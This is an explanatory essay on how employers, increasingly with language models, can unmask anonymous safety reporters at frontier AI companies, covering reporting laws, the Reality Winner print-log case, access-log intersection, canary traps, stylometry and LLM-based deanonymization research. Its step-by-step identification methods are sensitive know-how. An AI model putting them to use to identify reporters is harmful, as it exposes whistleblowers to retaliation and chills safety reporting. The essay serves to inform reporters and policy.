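# AI-powered workplace monitoring and the anonymity of safety reports

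## Anonymous safety reporting and what employers record about staff

In a safety report, a worker discloses that an organisation's product or conduct may endanger people. Workers may report internally, to a manager, a hotline or the board, or externally, to a regulator or a journalist. Many prefer to stay anonymous because the people they accuse often control their pay, their references and, at a technology company, their unvested shares. Whether they can depends partly on the channel they choose and partly on the records their employer already holds. Large employers record what staff write, which files they open and when they come and go, and AI has made those records much easier to search.

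Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, are a good place to study the problem because their staff are often the only people who can see a danger, and the firms build the best tools for reading large amounts of text.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied worked for the organisation at fault, and that roughly four fifths of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half made their first report internally, but by the last report at least 83% had gone to someone outside. So reporting tends to be drawn out, and colleagues may already know what a worker thinks by the time that worker wants anonymity.

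### Anonymous and confidential channels

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to tell, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not learn who the reporter is. People use the two words loosely, but the two channels can expose a reporter in different ways. Someone who receives a confidential report can break the promise, mislay a file or be ordered by a court to disclose the name. An anonymous reporter can still be identified from the report itself or from traces they left elsewhere.

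In one of Beri and Baker's cases, Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, spoke to New York Times reporters who knew who he was and protected him. In another, the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of files on offshore companies, instead kept their own identity secret.

Anonymity makes it hard for the recipient of a report to judge the source or ask follow-up questions. Many channels now allow follow-up through an inbox that the reporter can reopen later without giving a name. A lawyer who knows the reporter's name can also act as an intermediary without disclosing it to the agency. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept tips through either a lawyer or an anonymous online platform.

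### The channels open to AI company staff

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Right to Warn". Six of them signed anonymously. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported the signatories' accusation that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. The letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, repeated this demand in its 2025 post *Call on AI Companies*. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also discussed the letter in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and pointed out that a company can take serious risks without breaking any law, in which case many whistleblower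 statutes do not apply.

California then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and takes in over $500 million a year. Under the Labor Code section that FindLaw reproduces, such a company must run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports of catastrophic risk or of breaches of the Act. It must send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

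The section sets no technical standard for "anonymously", and two of its safeguards slightly weaken anonymity. Monthly updates bring the reporter back to the system repeatedly, and quarterly sharing may show the reporter's own words to senior people who know how their staff write.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps:

- Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, get protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Nobody is sure how many people that is.
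- Contractors fall outside, although AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws).
- A "catastrophic" risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The state can fine a company that retaliates only $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only a reporter with "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. Because of this gap, an employee who honestly believes a claim but has weak grounds for it could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then their job, and have no claim under the section. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one company publicly known to be a large frontier developer, OpenAI. That count is nearly a year old and depended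 on what companies had disclosed about their training runs.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers an anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI says dates from April 2024. The Compliance team manages the line, and the policy states that the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". (Metadata is data about a message, such as its time, sender or device.) The policy also counts leaks to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents outside the company's systems "unless protected by law". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and judged that it met SB 53's core structural requirements. But AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. It also noted that only the appendix for EU staff requires a reporter's consent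 before anyone shares identifying information.

Other companies have published less. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's promise that employees may report noncompliance anonymously. As of January 2026, AIWI had found no published whistleblowing policy from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. According to The Information, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for companies to publish these policies.

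On paper, the letter's signers got much of what they asked for, but not verifiable anonymity. OpenAI's statement about metadata may well be true, but the policy gives employees no way to check it.

In Europe, the regulator runs the reporting channel itself. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it anonymously, a much wider group than California's, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where reporters can answer questions and follow progress without identifying themselves. But downstream providers, firms that build on someone else's model, must give a name and contact details to use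 the Commission's complaints channel for them.

People could use the EU's whistleblower tool to report breaches of the AI Act for about eight months before the Whistleblower Directive protected them against retaliation. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quoted the EU body's warning that the Directive would cover such reports only from 2 August 2026. The Commission began enforcing the Act on the same date, and its notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists the tool among those now in use.

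The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress had not enacted the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act as of AIWI's January 2026 review.

### Retaliation, and whether staff trust the channels

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each, the researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. Where they could not settle a fact, they gave a range, counting every unknown case as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end.

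| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust termination | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% (4 people) |

These figures describe whistleblowers who succeeded and became famous, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the retaliation rate among ordinary reporters could easily be lower. The anonymity figure is even less representative, because people who stay hidden rarely appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. By contrast, AIWI's collection of cases from frontier AI and big technology companies has six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous reports. Of the four people in the 30-case study who sought anonymity, two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who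 leaked to The Intercept. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This share is weak evidence that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers may try it first. Three quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, and at that rate internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if their risk were no higher. A better reason for caution is the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only internally and not to the SEC.

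Evidence on what AI staff think is weaker. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. Movchan is a commercial agency, and someone who stays silent in a meeting might still use an anonymous line. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of workplaces in general by the software vendor Writer, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally.

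AIWI's interviews are more relevant, though they are anecdotes. One insider at an AI company felt uncomfortable even asking about the whistleblowing procedure. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier labs, who are asked to answer from a personal device on a private network. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivia that only an insider would know and a check of "metadata on survey completion", but the page describing this check also promises "no metadata collection". Even an organization that exists to protect insiders finds it hard to confirm that respondents are genuine while knowing nothing about them.

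### What employers record

Many of the relevant records exist before anyone buys monitoring software, because ordinary office and programming tools create them. A typical technology company holds:

- email and chat, with the full text, the sender, the recipients and the time;
- documents, often with earlier drafts and an access log, which shows who opened, copied, printed or sent a file and when;
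- code, stored change by change under each programmer's name;
- logins, with the account, the device and the network address;
- badge swipes and camera footage from doors and corridors;
- screen and keyboard activity, which may mean websites and applications or, at the intrusive end, individual keystrokes.

Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* lists most of these among the common forms of surveillance, along with GPS and social media monitoring. It puts the world market for employee-monitoring technology at more than $4 billion in 2026. It also cites a 2022 New York Times finding that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked the productivity of individual workers. That finding concerned output and pace, so it does not show how many of those employers read messages to find leakers.

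*As workplace surveillance grows*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in August 2026, reported that thousands of employers track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the AP that AI and data science now let employers build "dossiers" on staff and try to predict their behaviour. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised anyone using a work-issued machine to expect some kind of monitoring.

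The psychologist Cornelius König told Scientific American that many employers end up with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere" and no idea what to do with it. Even if monitoring data has no value for managing productivity, it can help an employer identify who sent an anonymous report, particularly if software can read all of it. Some companies also run insider-risk software, which scores employees' activity for signs of leaks.

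### How small the crowd gets

The anonymity set is the group of people any of whom could have made the report, given what the observer knows. Imagine a company with 4,000 employees and a report to a regulator about a failed safety test. The regulator knows only that the writer works there, so for the regulator the set has 4,000 members. The company can look further. Its access log shows that 60 people opened the test results before the report went in. The report also repeats a remark from a meeting of 25 people, 15 of whom are among the 60. For the company the set has shrunk to 15, or about a 7% chance each if all are equally likely. (It could still be wrong. One of the 15 may have told a friend, and the friend may have written the report.)

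The possible reporters are seldom equally likely. Suppose one of the 15 argued against the product's launch, and a manager puts 60% of the suspicion on that person and divides the other 40% evenly among the remaining 14. One measure of the remaining anonymity is the group's effective size, 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is the probability the manager assigns to each person. Here H is about 2.5 bits and the effective size is 5.6, so the reporter is hidden about as well as in a group of five or six equally likely people. A manager who wants to retaliate can do so on suspicion, without proof.

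Raising a concern internally can weaken the anonymity of a later report. OpenAI's policy advises that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", with the Integrity Line available for escalation. This is sensible engineering advice, but an employee who follows it and later reports anonymously will already have created a record of the same concern under their own name.

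Researchers test methods of identification by measuring their precision and recall. Precision is the share of a method's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of the people sought that it identifies correctly. If staff send ten anonymous reports and a method names an author for eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Setting the method to name someone only on a very strong match usually raises precision and lowers recall. Precision matters most to employees who did not write a report, because they could be wrongly named.

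An authorship test is closed-set if the true author is known to be among the candidates, and open-set if the author may not be. Closed-set tests are easier because the closest match is sometimes the author even when the match is poor. In an open-set test, the closest match may be an innocent person who writes a bit like the author, so the method also needs a way to reject every candidate. Identifying who sent a report through a staff-only hotline is nearly a closed-set test, while a leak to a newspaper is much more open because it could have come from a contractor, a former employee or somebody's spouse.

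An employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous safety report has information that an outside investigator lacks. Its staff list narrows the possible writers to a few thousand people. It also has years of writing from most of them, with names attached, and logs that show who could have known what. An outsider may have only the report and whatever the suspects have published. However, the employer faces limits that an outsider may not, including laws in some places against trying to identify the person who made a report.

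Reporters can reveal who they are through facts that few people knew, or through phrasing or code that resembles work under their own name. They can also leave traces when they prepare and send the report, such as a file opened late at night, a printout, or a connection from a company laptop. A promise about metadata covers only the sending, so a hotline that discards every address and timestamp may still receive a report whose facts or writing style identify the reporter.

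## Using access logs and document contents to narrow the suspects

An employer that has the text of an anonymous report can often shorten the list of possible authors without paying any attention to writing style. The author must have learned each specific claim somewhere, and a company with good access logs usually has a record of who could have learned it. The method has four steps:

1. Break the report into separate facts, such as a test result, a date or a remark in a meeting.
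2. Find the internal documents, messages and meetings that contain each fact.
3. For each fact, list everyone who had access to at least one of those places before the author sent the report.
4. Intersect the lists, keeping only the people who appear on all of them.

If Kᵢ is the set of people who could have known fact i in the report, the remaining suspects are K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. Each Kᵢ includes everyone who could have learned the fact from any source, such as a document, a chat channel or a colleague's summary. An investigator who overlooks a source may wrongly rule out the report's author.

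How much of a report's text the employer has depends on where the worker sent it. If the worker used a hotline that reports to the company's compliance team, the company has the full text. If the worker went to a regulator, the company may have to infer the contents from the regulator's questions. If the worker went to a newspaper, the company has the facts the journalist selected, possibly mixed with facts from other sources.

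### From 3,000 staff to three

Suppose an AI company with 3,000 staff obtains a copy of an anonymous report to a regulator. The report makes four claims: a new model failed a test of whether it would help with dangerous biology; the team then reran the test with an easier pass mark; a vice-president told a meeting that the launch date would not move; and the model gave harmful help in 14% of trials.

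| Fact | Where the company finds it | People with access | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Results document | 140 | 140 |
| Easier pass mark | A chat channel with 85 members and a planning note with 30 readers (15 people are in both groups) | 100 | 48 |
| Vice-president's remark | A meeting of 18 people, and notes sent to 9 others | 27 | 11 |
| The 14% figure | An early draft of the results; the final version has 11% | 12 | 3 |

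The last fact is a mistake that badly weakens the reporter's anonymity. Anyone who read the final document would have written 11%, so the error points to the few people who opened the draft before somebody corrected it. A reporter who carefully copies a number from their own notes can reveal their identity this way without realising that the number changed.

The second step removes fewer people than one might expect, because the 140 readers and the 100 people who knew about the pass mark come mostly from the same project. The two groups have 48 people in common. If they were independent random samples of the 3,000 staff, they would have about five in common (140 × 100 / 3,000). Facts that circulate within one team do little to separate its members. A report that mentioned both a biology test and a clause in a cloud-computing contract would narrow the suspects much further, since very few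 people deal with both.

An access record may list everyone who had permission to open a file or only those who opened it. In the example, 140 people opened the results, but perhaps 900 had permission to. A company that kept only permission lists would start with the larger group.

### Identifying a reporter without a name

Staff can leave their names out of a report and still identify themselves through an ordinary phrase. In *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024) show this with a fictitious chemical company, COLOURIFICS. Jane Doe, who works in its Colours and Lacquer group, sees the group's head, John Smith, pour a toxic substance into a sink. She wants to report him anonymously.

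One version of Jane's report names Smith, the date, the substance (polyurethane resin), the room and the clover-leaf-shaped sink, but includes nothing about Jane. Another version replaces Smith's name with his job title, but says the event happened "after our group meeting" on the fourth Tuesday of the month. The word "our" shows that the writer belongs to the group, which has five employees who could have written the report, and key-card logs can confirm that only they were there. If only Jane stayed behind when the meeting ended, the word "after" reduces the anonymity set from five to one.

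The version that names a person can therefore be safer for the reporter. The company can still look up who works for Smith and arrive at the same five people, but only if staff rarely work with other groups. If they often do, there are more suspects. Most redaction software removes names, which would have hidden Smith but left Jane exposed.

In a third version, the author writes only that somebody poured a liquid into a receptacle, on some date, in some room of the company. The author could now be any employee, assuming outsiders cannot get in. But as Staufer and colleagues point out, neither the company nor a court would follow up such a report. The author can omit some details with little loss, such as the shape of the sink, which probably has no bearing on whether Smith broke the law. The identity of the substance may well matter. Staufer and colleagues also learned from Whistleblower-Netzwerk,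 a German organisation that advises whistleblowers, that testimonies often include unnecessary personal details.

Some facts identify the reporter however carefully they are worded. Staufer and colleagues use Berendt and Schiffner's term "epistemic non-anonymizability" for the risk that comes from knowing something only a few people know. If Jane was the only witness, any report specific enough to act on points to her. Smith may not need a log, since he may remember who was standing there, although the example counts only recorded information. Using an untraceable connection and perfectly disguising her writing style would not protect Jane. She would need someone else to have been able to learn the fact, for example because she had told a colleague or because it appeared in a waste-disposal record that many people can open.

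Jane also has no good way to work out how exposed she is. In a tidy database, one could count the people who match a description, but free text can be cross-referenced with a vast amount of information that the writer often does not know exists. Jane may not know, for example, whether the doors recorded her colleagues leaving. The employer is better placed because it can at least run the search. Staufer and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can calculate the size of the anonymity set with any certainty. They add that no minimum size is safe, since a company could fire the whole department of five.

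### The print log in the Reality Winner case

US investigators used this method in 2017 to find the source of a Top Secret intelligence report sent to The Intercept. No one has described them using AI. In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017) told a magistrate that on 30 May the news outlet, hoping to prepare a story, gave a copy of the report to the agency that had written it. The agency noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.

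The crease suggested that the report had been printed, so investigators audited access to it and found that six people had printed it. The agency then examined those six people's desk computers and found that only one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had exchanged email with the outlet. The agency notified the FBI on 1 June. Two days later, Garrick spoke to Winner at her home, where she admitted printing the report and mailing it.

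The email turned out to have nothing to do with the leak. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, a separate affidavit for a search warrant described it as a request for a podcast transcript, answered by what looked like an automatic confirmation. Across a whole workforce, an email to the outlet would be almost useless as a clue. If one employee in fifty had sent one at some point, a workforce of 3,000 would include 60 such people. But among five innocent people who happened to print the same document, the chance that at least one had emailed the outlet is only about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). The print log turned a weak clue into a strong one, and it would have done so even if Winner had been innocent.

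BuzzFeed News also reported that a journalist at the outlet, trying to verify the document, sent a picture of it to another government contractor and mentioned that it had arrived with a postmark from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner worked. The contractor told the agency. Barton Gellman, who had reported on Edward Snowden's leaks, called the handling of the document a "catastrophic failure of source protection", according to Fortune (2017). Fortune nonetheless considered the traces on Winner's work computer far more revealing than anything on the paper itself.

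Winner's case is strong evidence that the method can work under favorable conditions. The document was secret, few people had reason to print it, the agency kept good logs, and investigators had a copy of the pages. If she had described the report to a journalist from memory, investigators would not have had a crease suggesting that it had been printed. They would have had to start with everyone who had opened it, a number the affidavit does not give.

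### Printer dots and marked copies

Fortune played down one clue on the paper, the printer dots. Many colour laser printers add a grid of tiny yellow dots to every page, too faint to notice without magnification or blue light. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time of printing. A good scan or photograph can preserve them.

Garrick's affidavit does not mention printer dots, and an employer with a complete print log already knows who printed a document and when. Dots help when several people have printed the same document, because they can link a particular sheet to a print job. In principle, they could have let investigators narrow six names to one without searching email. They are less useful if the reporter used a printer at home or in a copy shop, because the employer does not hold those records, and they are lost if the recipient retypes the text.

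Employers can also mark documents in advance by giving each reader a slightly different copy, a technique often called a canary trap. The copies might differ in whether they have one space or two after a full stop, use "begin" or "start", or include a particular comma. Twelve such differences, with two options each, produce 2¹² = 4,096 distinct versions, enough to give each of 3,000 employees a unique copy.

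A leaked excerpt may contain only some of the marks. If a newspaper quotes a paragraph with three of the twelve, the company can distinguish only eight patterns, and about 375 employees would share each one. The company can still compare that list of employees with its other lists of suspects. Retyping a document removes differences in spacing, and paraphrasing it also removes differences in wording. Only altered facts survive a paraphrase, such as a failure rate of 11.2% in one copy and 11.3% in another, but a company that plants those in its safety documents is giving its own engineers wrong numbers. Two employees who compare their copies line by line will discover the marks.

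Even an intact identifying mark proves only whose copy got out. That person may have forwarded the file, left it open on a screen or lost a laptop.

### What language models add

The second step, finding where a fact appears, has always been the slow one. If 3,000 staff each send 30 messages a day for 220 working days, they produce almost 20 million messages a year. One investigator reading 1,000 a day would need about 90 working years to read them. Keyword search helps only if the report and the internal record share words, and they often do not. For example, a reporter might write that the model "coached testers through a step it should have refused", while the internal record of the same event might read "refusals on protocol troubleshooting down to 61%".

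Language models make it practical to search by meaning. In a typical system, software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with a claim from the report and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then checks which of those passages state the same fact. Rewording a report gives little protection against this kind of search, because the report must keep its meaning to be useful.

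Language models can sometimes identify people from text after their names have been removed. Staufer and colleagues cite tests of Textwash, a program that strips identifying details from documents. In its makers' own assessment, Textwash successfully anonymised 82% of descriptions of famous people. In later research, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, identified 72.6% of the celebrities from that assessment on its first attempt. Celebrities are easier to identify because the model's training data included text about them. It would have no such information about an obscure engineer, but an employer can supply it by giving the model the company's archive.

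Models can also lengthen the list of suspects. A search that matches paraphrases may find a message in which someone from the test team tells a friend in another department about the failed test. The friend then belongs on the list, but an investigator who relied on the log of who opened the results document would have missed the friend and anyone the friend told. Good search therefore protects some innocent people by adding plausible suspects to a list that seemed short enough to identify the reporter.

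The larger change may be that searches take less work. In Winner's case, a Top Secret leak justified the agency's audit. Once a search takes minutes, a company can run one on a complaint that would never have justified a month of an investigator's time.

### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

At least one frontier AI company, OpenAI, reportedly does something like this already. Palazzolo's *Source*, a February 2026 story in The Information, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to catch leakers by cross-referencing news articles with access logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* says that when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the tool its text. The tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, then suggests files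 or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

That covers the first three steps of the method. Neither account describes the tool intersecting the lists or ranking individual employees, though a security team that had the lists could easily do both.

The evidence for this is thin. The Information's story rests on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI had ever caught anyone this way, and its article includes no error rate or response from the company. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers staff questions using Slack messages, Google Docs and other sources, and suggested that the leak-tracing tool might use the same design. If so, OpenAI would have needed to build very little. Any employer with an AI assistant that searches its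 files already has most of what such a tool needs.

In these accounts, the tool takes a news article as input. They contain no evidence that OpenAI runs it on reports to its anonymous Integrity Line, but the company technically could, because a report is also text and the search needs no metadata from the line.

A search for a leaker can end in dismissals, as one did at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, though no published account connects the tool to that case. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, the company began looking for a source after a September article about its Astra model. This was apparently The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which described a technique that improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its reasoning.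 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and dismissed them on 1 October.

OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had "confirmed" that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers deny breaking any rules. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate a security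 incident. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

None of these statements establishes that any of the three was the source for the Astra article. The search for one leak ended, at least publicly, in dismissals over other contacts with outsiders. Everyone on a shortlist faces this risk, including people who had nothing to do with the original disclosure, because a company that looks closely at a few employees may find something else it objects to. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to worry about security. Police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal. Searching logs for people who knew a fact works equally well for finding a spy, a gossip or someone reporting a danger, and the company cannot tell from the logs which of them it has found.

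### Where the method fails

This method can't narrow the suspects when the documents were shared with everyone. If the chief executive posts the test results to the whole company, the first list includes all 3,000 employees. A reporter who uses only facts from all-staff meetings and company-wide posts is hard to identify this way, although those are seldom the facts a regulator most needs.

Hearsay is more dangerous because the method still produces an answer, but it can be the wrong one. If an engineer describes the vice-president's remark over lunch and the listener writes the report, the intersection will include the engineer but not the author. This situation is not unusual, since staff at AI companies often talk about their work, and people worried about safety probably talk to each other more than most. Something a person saw directly, like the substance going down the sink at COLOURIFICS,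 may not appear in any document either.

Logs can also be incomplete or misleading. A company may delete them after 90 days, before a reporter who waits a year has come forward. If one person downloads a file and passes it round on a memory stick, or shows it to a room on a shared screen, the system will record a single reader. Someone who photographs a monitor leaves no entry in the print log. A program that opens files automatically to index or preview them can make it look as though an employee read something they never saw.

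Because of these gaps, using more facts makes the shortlist more likely to be wrong, even though it looks more precise. Suppose that for each fact there is a 90% chance that the true author is on the company's list, and that mistakes on different lists are independent. With four facts, the chance that the author is on every list is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So in the example of the 3,000 staff, there would be roughly a one in three chance that none of the three remaining suspects wrote the report.

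An investigator can allow for this by keeping anyone who appears on at least three of the four lists. The chance that the author is among them rises to about 95%, but the shortlist also grows. In the example, it might grow to 20 people: the three original suspects, eight who knew everything except the draft figure, and nine who read the draft but neither attended the meeting nor received its notes.

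## Identifying the author of a report from its text

An employer that has used access logs to narrow the suspects to 20 people can compare the anonymous report with other writing by those people. It can also skip the logs and compare the report with writing by its whole staff. Researchers call this authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text.

A text can reveal its author through style, meaning how they phrase things, or through content, such as a mention of an old job or an argument they often make. Several of the most striking recent results depend largely on content, so they provide little evidence about whether an employer could recognise somebody by style alone.

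### Turning a writing style into numbers

Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, works because people can say the same thing in many ways. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey updated in 2026, gives the example of "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". A writer who keeps making the same choices leaves a pattern, which software can count. Common features include:

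- function words, such as "the", "but" and "which", which hold sentences together and turn up in almost every text;
- character sequences, often three letters long, which pick up spelling ("ise" or "ize"), word endings and much else;
- punctuation, such as commas, semicolons and double spaces;
- errors, such as a word the writer always misspells;
- sentence length, word length and the order of parts of speech.

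The list of features to count can get long. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes, in describing a well-known feature set called Writeprints, that English has 17,576 possible three-letter sequences (26³). The counts for a text form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the software looks for the candidate whose vector is closest to it.

One simple way to measure closeness is Burrows's Delta. For each feature i, the software works out how far a text's rate lies from the average, in standard deviations: zᵢ = (rate − average) / standard deviation. Delta is the average gap between the report's z-scores and the candidate's:

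Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(report) − zᵢ(candidate)|

Suppose a company has two suspects, Ana and Ben, and measures five features. The rates below are invented and count uses per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Staff average | Standard deviation | Report | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 55 | 8 | 63 | 59 | 51 |
| "but" | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| "which" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Commas | 50 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 60 |
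| The letters "ise" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The report's rate for "the" is one standard deviation above average and Ana's is half a standard deviation above, so they differ by 0.5. Her gaps on the five features are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives a Delta of 0.6. Ben's are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, which gives a Delta of 2.3, so Ana is the closer match.

When an employer compares a report with samples of its employees' writing, one employee will be the closest match even if somebody else wrote the report. An open-set test allows for that possibility, so the employer needs a cutoff for how much the closest match can differ from the report before it names nobody.

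Real systems use many more features. Methods of this type mostly work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words, according to Wang. But a short list can do well in easy conditions. In one experiment in the survey, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. The researchers chose between two students at a time and picked the right one in 81.5% of cases using 60 function words, and in 88.1% using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

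### From disputed essays to 100,000 bloggers

Stylometry began with literary and historical puzzles, such as which of the *Federalist Papers* were by Alexander Hamilton and which by James Madison. It became a forensic tool in the 1990s and later helped expose J. K. Rowling as the author of a detective novel published under another name. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) credits Rao and Rohatgi with the first warning, in 2000, that stylometry could threaten internet users' anonymity.

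Most early tests of author identification had at most a few hundred candidate authors. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) used 100,000 bloggers. Given a few unsigned posts, its software ranked the right blogger first in over 20% of cases and among the top 20 in about 35%. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries.

They then had the software give no answer when its confidence was low. Precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall only halved, so the method could still correctly identify about 10,000 of the 100,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of posts, reaching 30–35% for bloggers with 40 to 50 posts, compared with an average of 20 posts per blogger, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The researchers warned that whistleblowers who did not disguise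 their style could lose their anonymity.

A list of 20 names that contains the author a third of the time is no use to somebody with no other information, but an employer can check those names against its access logs.

### Matching people by what they reveal

Classical methods count features that a researcher has defined in advance. A language model can read ordinary prose, notice that the writer used to work in a hospital and now lives in Leeds, and look for a person who fits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that does this in four stages:

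1. Extract: a model reads somebody's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as jobs, places, interests and passing remarks.
2. Search: software compares the summary with those of the candidates by meaning, as it can with company documents, and retrieves the most similar.
3. Reason: a model compares the best matches, perhaps 100 of them, and picks one or none. A stronger model may then check the choice.
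4. Calibrate: the system attaches a confidence score to each match and reports only those above a threshold.

In their main test of the full system, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. It was 0.1% for an older method that compared fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, and 4.4% for the search stage alone, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the candidates.

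Adding candidates did surprisingly little to protect people. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Few employers have 89,000 staff, so a reporter can't expect much safety from the size of the workforce against a method like this. (The result at the strictest setting is less settled. In the runs that varied the number of candidates, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% for the full pool.)

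Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names, links and usernames removed, and asked it to identify them. The agent correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person for 25, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

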